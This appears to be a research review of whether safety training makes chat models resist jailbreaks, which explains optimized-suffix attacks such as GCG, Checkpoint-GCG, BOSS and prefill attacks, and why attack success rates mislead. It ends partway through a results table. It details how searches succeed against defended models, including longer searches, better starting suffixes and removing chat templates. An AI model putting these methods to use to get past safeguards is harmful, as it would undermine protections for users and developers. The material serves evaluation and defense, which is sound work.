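# Does ordinary alignment training make language models harder to jailbreak?

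## The claim and the ways it can be wrong

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model give harmful help it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also produced them reliably by automatic search. The obvious remedy is to attack a model during training and train it on the jailbreaks this finds, but that takes a lot of computation. It would be convenient if ordinary safety training also protected models against jailbreaks.

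Papers fairly often report that ordinary alignment training makes language models harder to jailbreak, at least in part. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models only on plainly worded harmful requests, and three jailbreak methods outside that training then succeeded substantially less often. The models held up less well against WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that combine thousands of known tricks. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similarly uneven results. Training models on answers they had generated themselves helped most against attacks on the opening words of an answer. It also helped all three Qwen3 models tested against human-written jailbreaks, but the average success rate of those jailbreaks rose on both sizes of another model family, R1-Distill.

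### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of their training process, which included pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, attribute this to the scarcity of instructions paired with answers in web text, and add that a base model also reproduces the toxicity of its sources.

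In instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model on requests paired with good answers. Safety fine-tuning does the same with harmful requests, paired with refusals or safe replies. Preference optimization uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the second model or reinforcement learning, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

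In practice, developers combine these methods. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered adversarial prompts, wrote safe demonstrations for them, and trained a reward model specifically for safety. It then used context distillation, which meant putting an instruction to be safe in front of a prompt, collecting the more cautious answers, and training the model to give those answers without the instruction.

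Ordinary alignment training works well on plain requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 models saved after successive training stages on the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, which fell to 3.0% after supervised instruction tuning. The rate rose again after preference optimization, and was 3.9% for the final Instruct model. However, the researchers sent each request only once and did not try to get around refusals.

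### Counting jailbreaks

Hand-written jailbreaks rely on a story or a framing. Carlini and colleagues recall an early one against ChatGPT in which the user posed as a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should never say. Optimized attacks instead use an automated search to find text that improves a numerical score. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the harmful request and repeatedly changes them, using the model's gradients as a guide, to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The string need not make sense to a human reader.

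The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. In the form that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out, with n requests and up to K answers to each,

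ASR = (number of requests with at least one answer that passes the judge) / n.

Repeated attempts raise the rate because it counts requests, not answers. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, or about 60% for 90 attempts, even though the attack is no better at the ninetieth attempt than at the first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs can be compared only when both estimate the same sort of quantity and both measure it validly. A single-attempt rate and a best-of-90 rate measure different things, whatever statistics are used to compare them.

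The attacker's access to the model also matters. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further separates black-box attackers who see the probabilities of the output tokens from those who see only text. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a no-box setting, where the target gives no feedback and the attacker has to prepare the prompt elsewhere.

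GCG needs gradients, so to attack a closed model, a researcher computes the suffix on an open model and hopes it also works on the closed one. This is called a transfer attack. A direct attack runs the search on the model being tested. Low success for a transfer attack is poor evidence of resistance, since the suffix may work only on the model used to compute it. Tan and colleagues found that GCG prompts transferred best to models fine-tuned from the pretrained model on which the search had run.

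### Training with and without attacks

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the right response to each attack. *HarmBench* (2024) added a strong automated attack to safety training in this way and obtained the best resistance to GCG reported up to then. That result is unsurprising, because the model had trained on the kind of attack used to test it. Incidental robustness, meaning resistance that comes from training without any attacks optimized against the model, is more surprising.

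Training on a fixed collection of old jailbreak prompts falls between the two. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes the WildJailbreak training set as containing about 262,000 prompts with responses. An automated system mined real conversations between users and chatbots for jailbreak tactics, found some 5,700 clusters of them, and combined several tactics at a time into new prompts. A model trained on this set has been trained on jailbreaks, so its resistance to similar prompts is learned. It has not been trained on suffixes computed from its own gradients, so resistance to GCG would still count as incidental, though careful researchers would report what the collection contained.

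Describing a model's training as "adversarial" does not establish that it used attacks optimized against the model during training. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) lists manual red teaming (people trying to break the model by hand) and "adversarial training" for the Llama 2 chat models, but the safety procedure in *Llama 2* uses gathered prompts. Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image classifiers that training on precomputed attacks generalizes badly. They argue that only attacks optimized inside the training loop have given meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used there.

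### Where the question came from

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tested whether two existing search methods could make three models produce a toxic phrase in the middle of a chat by changing up to 30 tokens of the user's text. When the altered tokens came after the question, the stronger method, ARCA, succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, neither of which had any alignment training. It succeeded in 8% of cases on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to behave well in conversation.

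The attack's failure against fine-tuned models could mean either that fine-tuning had made them robust or that the attack was weak. To test the attack's strength, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely word, which guaranteed that a solution existed, and then checked whether search methods could find one. ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests, and only 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Because it missed most of the solutions known to exist, its failure against a model does not prove that the model has none. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search method would break aligned text models too.

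A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GCG attack, which obtained harmful behavior from Vicuna-7B on 99 of 100 requests. This 99% is not strictly comparable with the 8% from the earlier experiment, because the goals differ. Under the same attack, with a separate suffix for each request, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful behavior on 56. GCG suffixes were new, so neither model's developers could have trained against them, yet Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted far better than Vicuna-7B.

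How much harder Llama 2 was to jailbreak than Vicuna depended on the search method. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix over 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. With GCG, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2, a gap of 14 points. With AutoPrompt, an older and weaker method, the rates were 98% and 35%, a gap of 63 points. Testing with AutoPrompt alone would have made Llama 2 look much more robust than it was.

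Success rates varied more for transfer attacks. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes computed on open models and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. They broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They asked whether alignment was making models more robust, but gave two reasons for caution. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which probably made its suffixes work unusually well on OpenAI's models, and Claude's chat interface appeared to have a separate filter on incoming text. They ended by asking whether more "standard" alignment training might already solve part of the problem, and whether changes to pretraining could help.

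The original contrast has since become harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues reran GCG on 50 requests with half the original number of search steps. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack succeeded on 90% of requests for Vicuna and 34% for Llama 2. When a language model scored the answers using a stricter guide, the rates fell to 34% and 18%. By the stricter count, Vicuna also gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests without any attack, while Llama 2 gave none. The suffix thus added 10 points for Vicuna and 18 for Llama 2, which reverses the 2023 ordering. These are differences of only five and nine requests, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. But much of Llama 2's advantage in this small test came from how it handled requests without the suffix.

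### Four explanations of one falling number

Suppose that a team gives a chat model another round of safety fine-tuning and runs the same optimized attack before and after. Of 200 harmful requests, the attack succeeds on 120 before the training and 40 afterwards, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 60% to 20%. The model may resist attack better, but the team would see the same fall if the model now refused more requests of every kind, if the judge missed harmful answers from the new model, or if the attack was too weak to find the openings that remain.

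Three further measurements would separate these cases. All the figures below are invented, and each cell gives the result before and after the training.

| Further measurement | Model resists better | Model refuses more of everything | Judge misses harmful answers | Attack was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 4% → 5% | 4% → 48% | 4% → 5% | 4% → 5% |
| Same attack, with people reading every answer | 61% → 21% | 61% → 21% | 63% → 55% | 61% → 21% |
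| Stronger attack, with people reading every answer | 72% → 27% | 72% → 27% | 72% → 66% | 72% → 70% |

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. The team should therefore also test harmless requests, preferably ones worded like the harmful set, and attach an optimized suffix to some of them in case the model has merely learned to refuse odd-looking text. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the instruction tuning that lowered attack success also raised refusals of benign prompts. Attackers do get less out of such a model, but that doesn't show that it has become better at telling harmful requests from others.

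Judge error is easy to introduce because safety training changes how a model writes. If the trained model opens with an apology and then gives harmful help, a judge that looks for refusal phrases will mark the answer safe. In the invented case, human readers find harmful help in 70 of the 160 answers the judge passed. Adding the 40 answers it marked harmful brings the true count after training to 110 of 200, or 55%. A judge that marked harmless answers as harmful before training would also create a false fall in the measured rate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that an answer can avoid any explicit refusal and still contain nothing useful to the attacker.

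People who rate answers should not know which model wrote them. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters labelled 300 answers without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. Where the raters agreed, they found that the judge had wrongly labelled five answers as harmful and none as safe.

A weak attack is harder to rule out, because the team can always try a stronger one. It can give the search more steps and fresh starting points, change the opening words the search aims for, or switch to another kind of search. The team should also check that it computed the suffixes on the newly trained model. If it reused the old ones, it ran a transfer attack, and the 20% is evidence only that the old suffixes work less well on the new model. The known-solution test of Carlini and colleagues separately checks whether the search can find attacks that are known to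 exist.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started from a Llama 3 model whose refusal behavior had been removed by editing its weights, then retrained it with signals read from its internal activity. The retrained model withstood GCG better than the original Llama 3 did, but the paper itself acknowledges that attacks not adapted to the training cannot establish security. Nasr and colleagues redesigned attacks for twelve published defenses, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against the majority of the twelve.

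No single measurement directly shows that a model has become more resistant to jailbreaks, so that conclusion depends on ruling out the other explanations for a fall in attack success. Several of those explanations can each account for part of the same fall. Suppose a team reports that the attack success rate fell 40 points, from 60% for the earlier model to 20% for the later one. Human readers then check the responses and raise the later model's rate to 30%, and a longer search for attacks raises it to 50%. The same checks put the earlier model at 72%, which leaves a difference of 22 points. Those 22 points count as better resistance only if the later model still answers harmless requests as readily as the earlier one did.

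## How GCG works and how its settings change the result

A longer search can erase much of an apparent gain in robustness, so an ASR means little without the settings of the attack that produced it. For GCG, these include how many steps the search takes, how many tokens it may change, where it starts, and what text it tries to make the model produce. Many evaluations reuse the original settings from 2023, which can be too weak for a model that has since had more safety training.

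### The objective

GCG needs a number to optimize, and the harmfulness of an answer is hard to quantify. Zou and colleagues instead used it to maximize the probability that the model begins its answer with a fixed phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. They expected that a model would usually comply after beginning this way. People writing jailbreaks by hand had already tried something similar by telling the model how to begin.

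A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If x is the request, s is the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the chosen opening, the loss is

loss(s) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x, s) = −[log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + …].

The search changes only the suffix, s. The loss would be zero if the model had a probability of 1 of beginning with the chosen words. If a new suffix raises the probability of that opening from 0.001 to 0.2, the loss falls from 6.9 to 1.6 (using natural logarithms).

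Zou and colleagues considered other targets. Requiring a complete harmful answer would be needlessly strict, because many different answers would serve an attacker, and a suffix built around one of them would not work for other requests. If the target were only the first token, a suffix could make the model agree to do something else, such as tell a joke. A target that restates the request keeps the answer on the subject.

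### One round of the search

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change a suffix by tiny amounts, as they can with the pixels of an image. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens.

GCG improves one suffix a token at a time. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to estimate how much swapping in each vocabulary token at each position would lower the loss, then lists the most promising replacements for each position. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. So GCG draws a random batch of swaps from the lists, runs the model on each resulting suffix, and measures the actual loss. The suffix with the lowest loss in the batch starts the next round, even if it is worse than the one it replaces.

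*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on improving GCG, gives typical settings: a 20-token suffix, 256 replacements listed for each position, a batch of 128, and 500 rounds. Each round lists 5,120 possible swaps and tests 128 of them, so a full run tests at most 64,000 suffixes.

Small changes to this procedure can greatly affect how often it succeeds. The older AutoPrompt method picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests swaps across the whole suffix. Both need about the same computation for a given batch size. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna produce specified harmful strings word for word, GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

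To find one suffix that works for many requests, GCG adds up the losses for all of them. Zou and colleagues started with a single request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far.

### Why a low loss need not mean a harmful answer

The loss combines all the tokens of the opening into one number, so it can hide a single unlikely token. For example, a ten-token opening with a total probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.6, however that probability is spread across the tokens. If it is spread evenly, each token has a probability of about 0.85, and a model that always picks the most likely next token will produce the whole opening. But the total is also 0.2 if the first token has a probability of 0.2 and the other nine each have a probability of 1. If the start of an apology has the remaining 0.8, the same model will refuse every time.

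A model can also produce the target opening and then refuse or write something useless. It may also give harmful help after a different opening. Xiao and colleagues point out that the loss often stays well above zero on requests that a suffix has already jailbroken. A search that minimizes the average loss over many requests can therefore keep optimizing for requests where it has already succeeded.

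They ran several searches against Llama-2-7B-Chat and chose one of the resulting suffixes. The suffix with the lowest average loss succeeded on 55.0% of the test requests. When they also considered how many training requests had a low loss and how high the loss was on the hardest half, the suffix they chose succeeded on 78.7%.

### The Purple Problem

Evaluating a jailbreak is normally difficult both because an attack has to be found and because someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) removed the second difficulty. They trained models never to write the word "purple", and counted an answer as a failure if and only if it contained "purple" or "Purple", which a computer can check perfectly. The attack's target was an answer that began with "Purple", so reaching the target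 was itself a failure of the defense.

Kim and colleagues used three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-IT (an instruction-tuned version of the first Llama), Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", on 17 topics, and the researchers set aside 285 for testing. For each training question, ChatGPT also wrote one answer with "purple" and one without. The researchers used DPO to train the models to prefer the answer without "purple". They trained separate copies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used in RLHF.

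On ordinary test questions, the three models avoided the word in 11% to 15% of their answers before DPO and in all of them afterward. Kim and colleagues then ran GCG on ten training questions to find a shared suffix. When they added this suffix to the test questions, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

However, GCG needed more generous settings to do this. Kim and colleagues report the following suffix lengths and numbers of steps.

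| Version | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against "purple" | 20 tokens, 100 steps | 20 tokens, 50 steps | 50 tokens, 100 steps |
| PPO | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps | 50 tokens, 200 steps |
| DPO | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 100 tokens, 1,000 steps | 200 tokens, 1,500 steps |
| DPO, then adversarial training | 300 tokens, 2,300 steps | 100 tokens, 500 steps | 200 tokens, 3,000 steps (failed) |
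| Adversarially trained, attacked without the chat template | not reported | not reported | 300 tokens, 1,000 steps |

A researcher who had settled on 20 tokens and 100 steps, which was enough for the original Llama-IT, could easily have concluded that DPO had made the model robust. But the figures are only a rough guide to how much effort an attack takes, because Kim and colleagues reported settings that worked and did not look for the smallest that would. The DPO rows give the average number of steps over 30 suffixes, while the other rows describe the single best suffix. That may be why Vicuna appears to become easier to attack after adversarial training.

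For the adversarial training, Kim and colleagues computed suffixes against the DPO models, added them to half of the training questions, and trained the models further. The models then resisted new suffixes computed against the DPO models every time. But when the researchers ran GCG directly on the adversarially trained models, Llama-IT avoided the word "purple" in only 8.7% of its answers and Vicuna in none. The training also made the models worse at avoiding the word in French. When asked the questions in French, Vicuna avoided "violet", the French word for purple, in 24.6% of its answers, down from 99.6% before the adversarial training. The other two models fell to around 70%.

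Llama-2-Chat was harder to break. Even with 200 tokens, 3,000 steps and a starting suffix that Kim and colleagues had found by hand, GCG produced only oddly capitalized versions of the word, which the rule did not count, though a person might well have. GCG succeeded only after the researchers removed the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. The model then avoided the word in only 7.7% of its answers. Anyone with the weights can remove the template, but someone using a chat website normally can't, and with the template in place even the strongest search the researchers tried failed.

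The Purple Problem is easier for the attacker than a real jailbreak, because one word is enough, while a harmful answer usually has to be long and correct. But it is also easier for the defender. The rule was unambiguous, the training data contained no mistakes, and the models followed the rule on every ordinary test question. A longer search still made them break it, so unclear rules and faulty data cannot be the only reasons safety training fails against optimized attacks.

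### The starting suffix

GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks. From there it can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap in its batches improves much, even though far better suffixes exist. In *Alignment Under Pressure*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) looked for better starting points by attacking copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, first attacks the model as it was before the defense, which is easy. It then uses the successful suffix as the starting point against the next saved copy, and so on up to the finished model. Neighboring copies differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one often needs few changes, and sometimes none, to work on the next.

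In their jailbreak experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples published by Bianchi and colleagues. They limited the attack suffix to five tokens. When every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, standard GCG with 500 steps had an ASR of 56%, and Checkpoint-GCG had 68%. On StrongREJECT, a rubric that runs from 0 for no useful help to 1 for a complete and convincing answer, standard GCG scored 0.34 and Checkpoint-GCG scored 0.50.

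The better starting point may not explain all of this increase. Checkpoint-GCG worked through 89 saved copies and could run up to 1,000 steps on each, while standard GCG had 500 steps in total. The jailbreak experiment did not compare the two methods at the same number of steps.

Yang and colleagues did make that comparison for prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material the model is processing, such as a web page. Their main target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign, a defense that uses DPO to teach a model to ignore such instructions. An attack succeeded if the model began its answer with the word "Hacked". Standard GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 samples with 500 steps, while Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 88%. Giving standard GCG as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used raised its success rate only marginally.

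Other starting points helped less. Restarting from random text whenever the search stalled, with 500 steps in total, left the success rate at 6%, as did starting from repeated copies of the target word. Starting from a suffix that had already worked on another sample raised it to 16%.

Running GCG for more steps is sometimes enough to make it succeed. Yang and colleagues also attacked StruQ, an earlier defense that marks the boundary between instructions and data, by searching for one suffix that would work on many inputs. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, standard GCG with 500 steps per training sample found a suffix that worked on none of 500 new inputs from another dataset. With as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used, standard GCG found a suffix that worked on 83.8%. Checkpoint-GCG reached 96.2%, so most of the original gap between the two methods came from the number of steps.

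Few attackers have access to the copies of a model saved during training. But if the weights from before and after the defense are both public, an attacker can blend them to make substitutes for those copies. Yang and colleagues made a series of 51 models this way, changing the blend in small increments. With these models, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 samples against SecAlign, taking about 1,200 steps on average.

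### Target phrase, template and length

A model could become less likely to begin its answer with the one phrase that GCG targets, yet remain just as willing to help after a different beginning. An evaluator can check for this by changing the target. Xiao and colleagues found that standard GCG succeeded on 43.7% of requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 64.3% for GJO, a variant that drops some requirements on the form and final tokens of the opening.

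The search must also format the text around the suffix exactly as the test does, because a suffix that works in one template may fail in another. When Yang and colleagues reran published GCG tests of StruQ and SecAlign, they found that the original code had computed the loss with one template and tested the suffix with another. They think this probably made the defenses look stronger than they were. Both the original tests and the reruns used 500 steps. For Mistral-7B-Instruct defended with StruQ, the ASR was 15% in the original test and 88% in the rerun. With SecAlign, it was 1% in the original and 18% in the rerun.

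A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can cause the same problem. Kim and colleagues added one that told Llama-2-Chat not to write "purple". The model avoided the word 86.3% of the time against suffixes computed without this instruction, but 0.7% of the time against suffixes computed with it.

Longer suffixes give the search more tokens to change, and attacks on the trained models in the Purple Problem mostly needed them. But a longer suffix can work less well on new samples. Yang and colleagues computed shared suffixes of 20, 25 and 30 tokens on ten training samples, against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign. All three worked on every training sample, but on 198 new samples their success rates were 75.3%, 64.1% and 45.5%, respectively. The longer suffixes probably fitted the ten training samples too closely. A test with a shared suffix should therefore try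 several lengths.

In the original tests on Llama 2, a suffix shared across requests had a higher success rate than suffixes found by a separate search for each request, 84% against 56%. This is surprising because a separate search can adapt to its request, while a shared suffix must work on requests that were not used to find it. Searching over several requests at once may have helped GCG avoid suffixes that nearly worked for one request but could not be improved enough to succeed. An evaluator who tries only one of the two approaches may miss the stronger one.

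### Reused suffixes

GCG suffixes sometimes transfer, so researchers can take some from an earlier paper and skip the search, but reused suffixes may work less well. Ball and Panickssery (2024), in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared many kinds of jailbreak to see whether they work through similar mechanisms inside a model. Their adversarial suffixes had an ASR of only about 3% on Vicuna-13B. A reader, Jannes Elstner, noted that the original GCG paper had reported more than 95% and asked whether the new study had used a stricter definition of success. Elstner also suggested that the model might be producing the agreeable opening and then refusing.

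Panickssery replied that the cause was simpler. They had reused existing GCG suffixes without optimizing them again for the model and the request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". When they did optimize them, GCG gave results in line with other effective jailbreaks. They updated the post and the paper, which now lists the reused and newly optimized suffixes separately. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) appeared in its final form at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

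The low figure did little harm because nobody was trying to show that Vicuna was robust. In a paper about a new safety training method, the same shortcut could have produced the main result. Elstner's explanation was reasonable, and nobody could have told from the ASR alone that it was wrong.

The gap between transfer and direct attacks is easy to see in the results of Xiao and colleagues. GCG suffixes computed on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat succeeded on 6.5% of requests when applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Those computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself succeeded on 43.7%. (The table with the transfer result labels its standard deviations as placeholders, so it gives no reliable idea of how much the 6.5% varies between runs.)

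Suffixes transfer better between similar models. Yang and colleagues applied a shared suffix from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a similar base and a newer version of the defense. The suffix succeeded 63.9% of the time unchanged and 78.3% after five more steps of GCG on the new model. Suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it. An evaluator could have reported that Meta-SecAlign-8B was highly vulnerable or completely secure, depending on which model supplied the suffix.

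### Stronger searches

Researchers keep improving GCG, so a model that survives it in 2026 has passed a different test from one that survived it in 2023. Standard GCG spends all 500 of its search steps improving a single suffix. BOSS, the method in *Breadth Beats Depth*, uses the same total to run ten searches of 30 steps each and then continue the four most promising for another 50 steps each.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three runs. Xiao and colleagues computed each suffix on 20 requests and tested it on the 200 requests in HarmBench's standard test set. Search time fell from 471 minutes to 195. Using more initial searches helped only up to a point, and results were often best with about ten.

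The success rates are hard to compare with those in other papers because the prompts also told the model how to begin its answer and placed the optimized text before the request. The comparison between GCG and BOSS is sounder, since both used the same arrangement. The benefit of BOSS also varied when the researchers applied the optimized text to other models. It raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 43.3% to 80.5%, but on Gemma-7B only from 5.8% to 7.2%.

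*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to improve the search. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods, and let it write, test and revise new ones with a fixed amount of computation for each test. Its target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful message as safe. With equal computation, the agent's best method succeeded on 80% of 40 requests that the agent had not seen, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

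The results also show that judging an attack by its loss can be misleading. On the single request the agent used to develop its methods, an earlier method called TAO reached a loss of 0.01, while the agent's best method reached only 0.13. On the 40 new requests, TAO's average loss was 1.23 and its success rate was 30%. The agent's method had an average loss of 0.23.

In a second experiment, the agent developed its attack methods on three unrelated models, trying to make them produce random strings of tokens. One of these methods then succeeded on all 50 test samples in a prompt injection attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The best earlier method had succeeded on 82%, even with its settings automatically tuned. Most of the agent's progress came from combining and adjusting existing ideas, so much of what a far better attack needed was already public. That makes the result more worrying for anyone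 who has tested a defense with one standard attack.

Neither *Breadth Beats Depth* nor *Claudini* compared a model before and after safety training. A better search might raise the success rate equally for both versions and leave the benefit of the training intact. Or it might jailbreak the trained version almost as often as the original, much as GCG removed most of the advantage Llama 2 had over Vicuna under AutoPrompt.

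### Higher cost or an unfinished search

Papers often say that safety training makes a model "harder to optimize" against. This can mean that a successful attack takes more computation, or that the search stopped before it found an attack it could easily have found.

Llama-IT in the Purple Problem seems to have required more computation to break. The attack eventually worked after the suffix grew from 20 tokens to 300 and the search from 100 steps to 2,300. Kim and colleagues also found that GCG's loss fell more slowly on models trained with more data, although running it longer still broke them completely. A service that limits message length could block the longer suffix, and the longer search could deter an attacker who needs a new suffix for every request. The longer search matters less if one suffix works for many requests, because the attacker runs it only once. Kim and colleagues spent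 an average of 12 hours on a single A100 graphics processor for each suffix, which anyone willing to rent one could afford.

GCG's failures against SecAlign look more like unfinished searches. Almost half of Checkpoint-GCG's successful attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct took fewer than 1,000 steps, including those spent on earlier copies of the model. Standard GCG failed on most of the same samples with the same number of steps. Working suffixes therefore existed, and someone with the saved copies could find many of them in relatively few steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to where the search starts.

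The random strings in *Claudini* are another example. The suffix was longer than the string the model had to produce, so it could in principle contain an instruction to repeat that string, and a solution was therefore known to exist. Yet the best of 25 earlier methods, after 100 rounds of tuning each, had an average loss of 1.41.

Plotting the success rate against the number of steps helps to distinguish a search that safety training has slowed from one that has got stuck. Suppose GCG needs 200 steps to succeed on half of the requests before safety training and 2,000 afterwards. The training has made this particular search take ten times as many steps. Now suppose instead that the success rate after training levels off at 20% by step 300, and that a different starting suffix raises it to 60%. The first search was stuck, so the 20% reflected the limits of that search more than the model's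 resistance to attack.

Even a tenfold increase in the number of steps needed to find a jailbreak applies only to the search that the researchers used. A successful attack proves that a jailbreak can be found in the number of steps the attacker took, but a failed attack does not prove that finding one takes more. Someone with a better starting point or a newer algorithm may find a suffix in fewer steps than the researchers' search needed before the safety training.

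## Why refusal training may leave room for optimized attacks

GCG can find working suffixes for models that refuse almost every plainly worded harmful request. Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for how much additional refusal training could help.

### Refusals that depend on their first words

Refusals are formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time with no required opening, 16.4% when its answers had to begin with "I cannot", and 2.1% when they had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary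 text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make it look safe by changing little more than the opening words. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

To find out whether real safety training works this way, they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At each position they showed both versions the request and the harmful answer so far, then measured how much their predictions of the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

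KL = Σ p_chat(v) × log[p_chat(v) / p_base(v)],

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much more as the base model would. Prefill attacks, which supply the first words of the answer, exploit this. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

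The training data partly explain the pattern. People who write example refusals don't start by giving harmful help and then switch to refusing. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would have written after one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue mathematically that ordinary fine-tuning changes the first words of a refusal most because base models already predict the later words better. The push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. The proof assumes that the later probabilities approach 1. Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose sharply after the first tokens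 in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they count probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At 0.5, half the push remains, so the argument explains why the model learns less on later tokens, but not why it would learn nothing on them. According to *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), training also favors early tokens because they influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from more of the loss.

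Shallow alignment would leave models vulnerable to GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer agreeably. Safety training makes that opening less likely. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) compared the scores that models give to refusing and agreeing tokens at the start of an answer. In three model families, alignment widened the gap in favor of refusing on 97.5% to 99.8% of toxic prompts. But a wide gap at the first token gives little protection if a suffix can close it and the model then continues as its base version would.

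### Training a model to recover

If refusal training falls short because it affects only the first few tokens of an answer, training that also affects later tokens should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. The other half of the time, they started the answer with 1 to 100 tokens of harmful help and trained the model to break off and refuse. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

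| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
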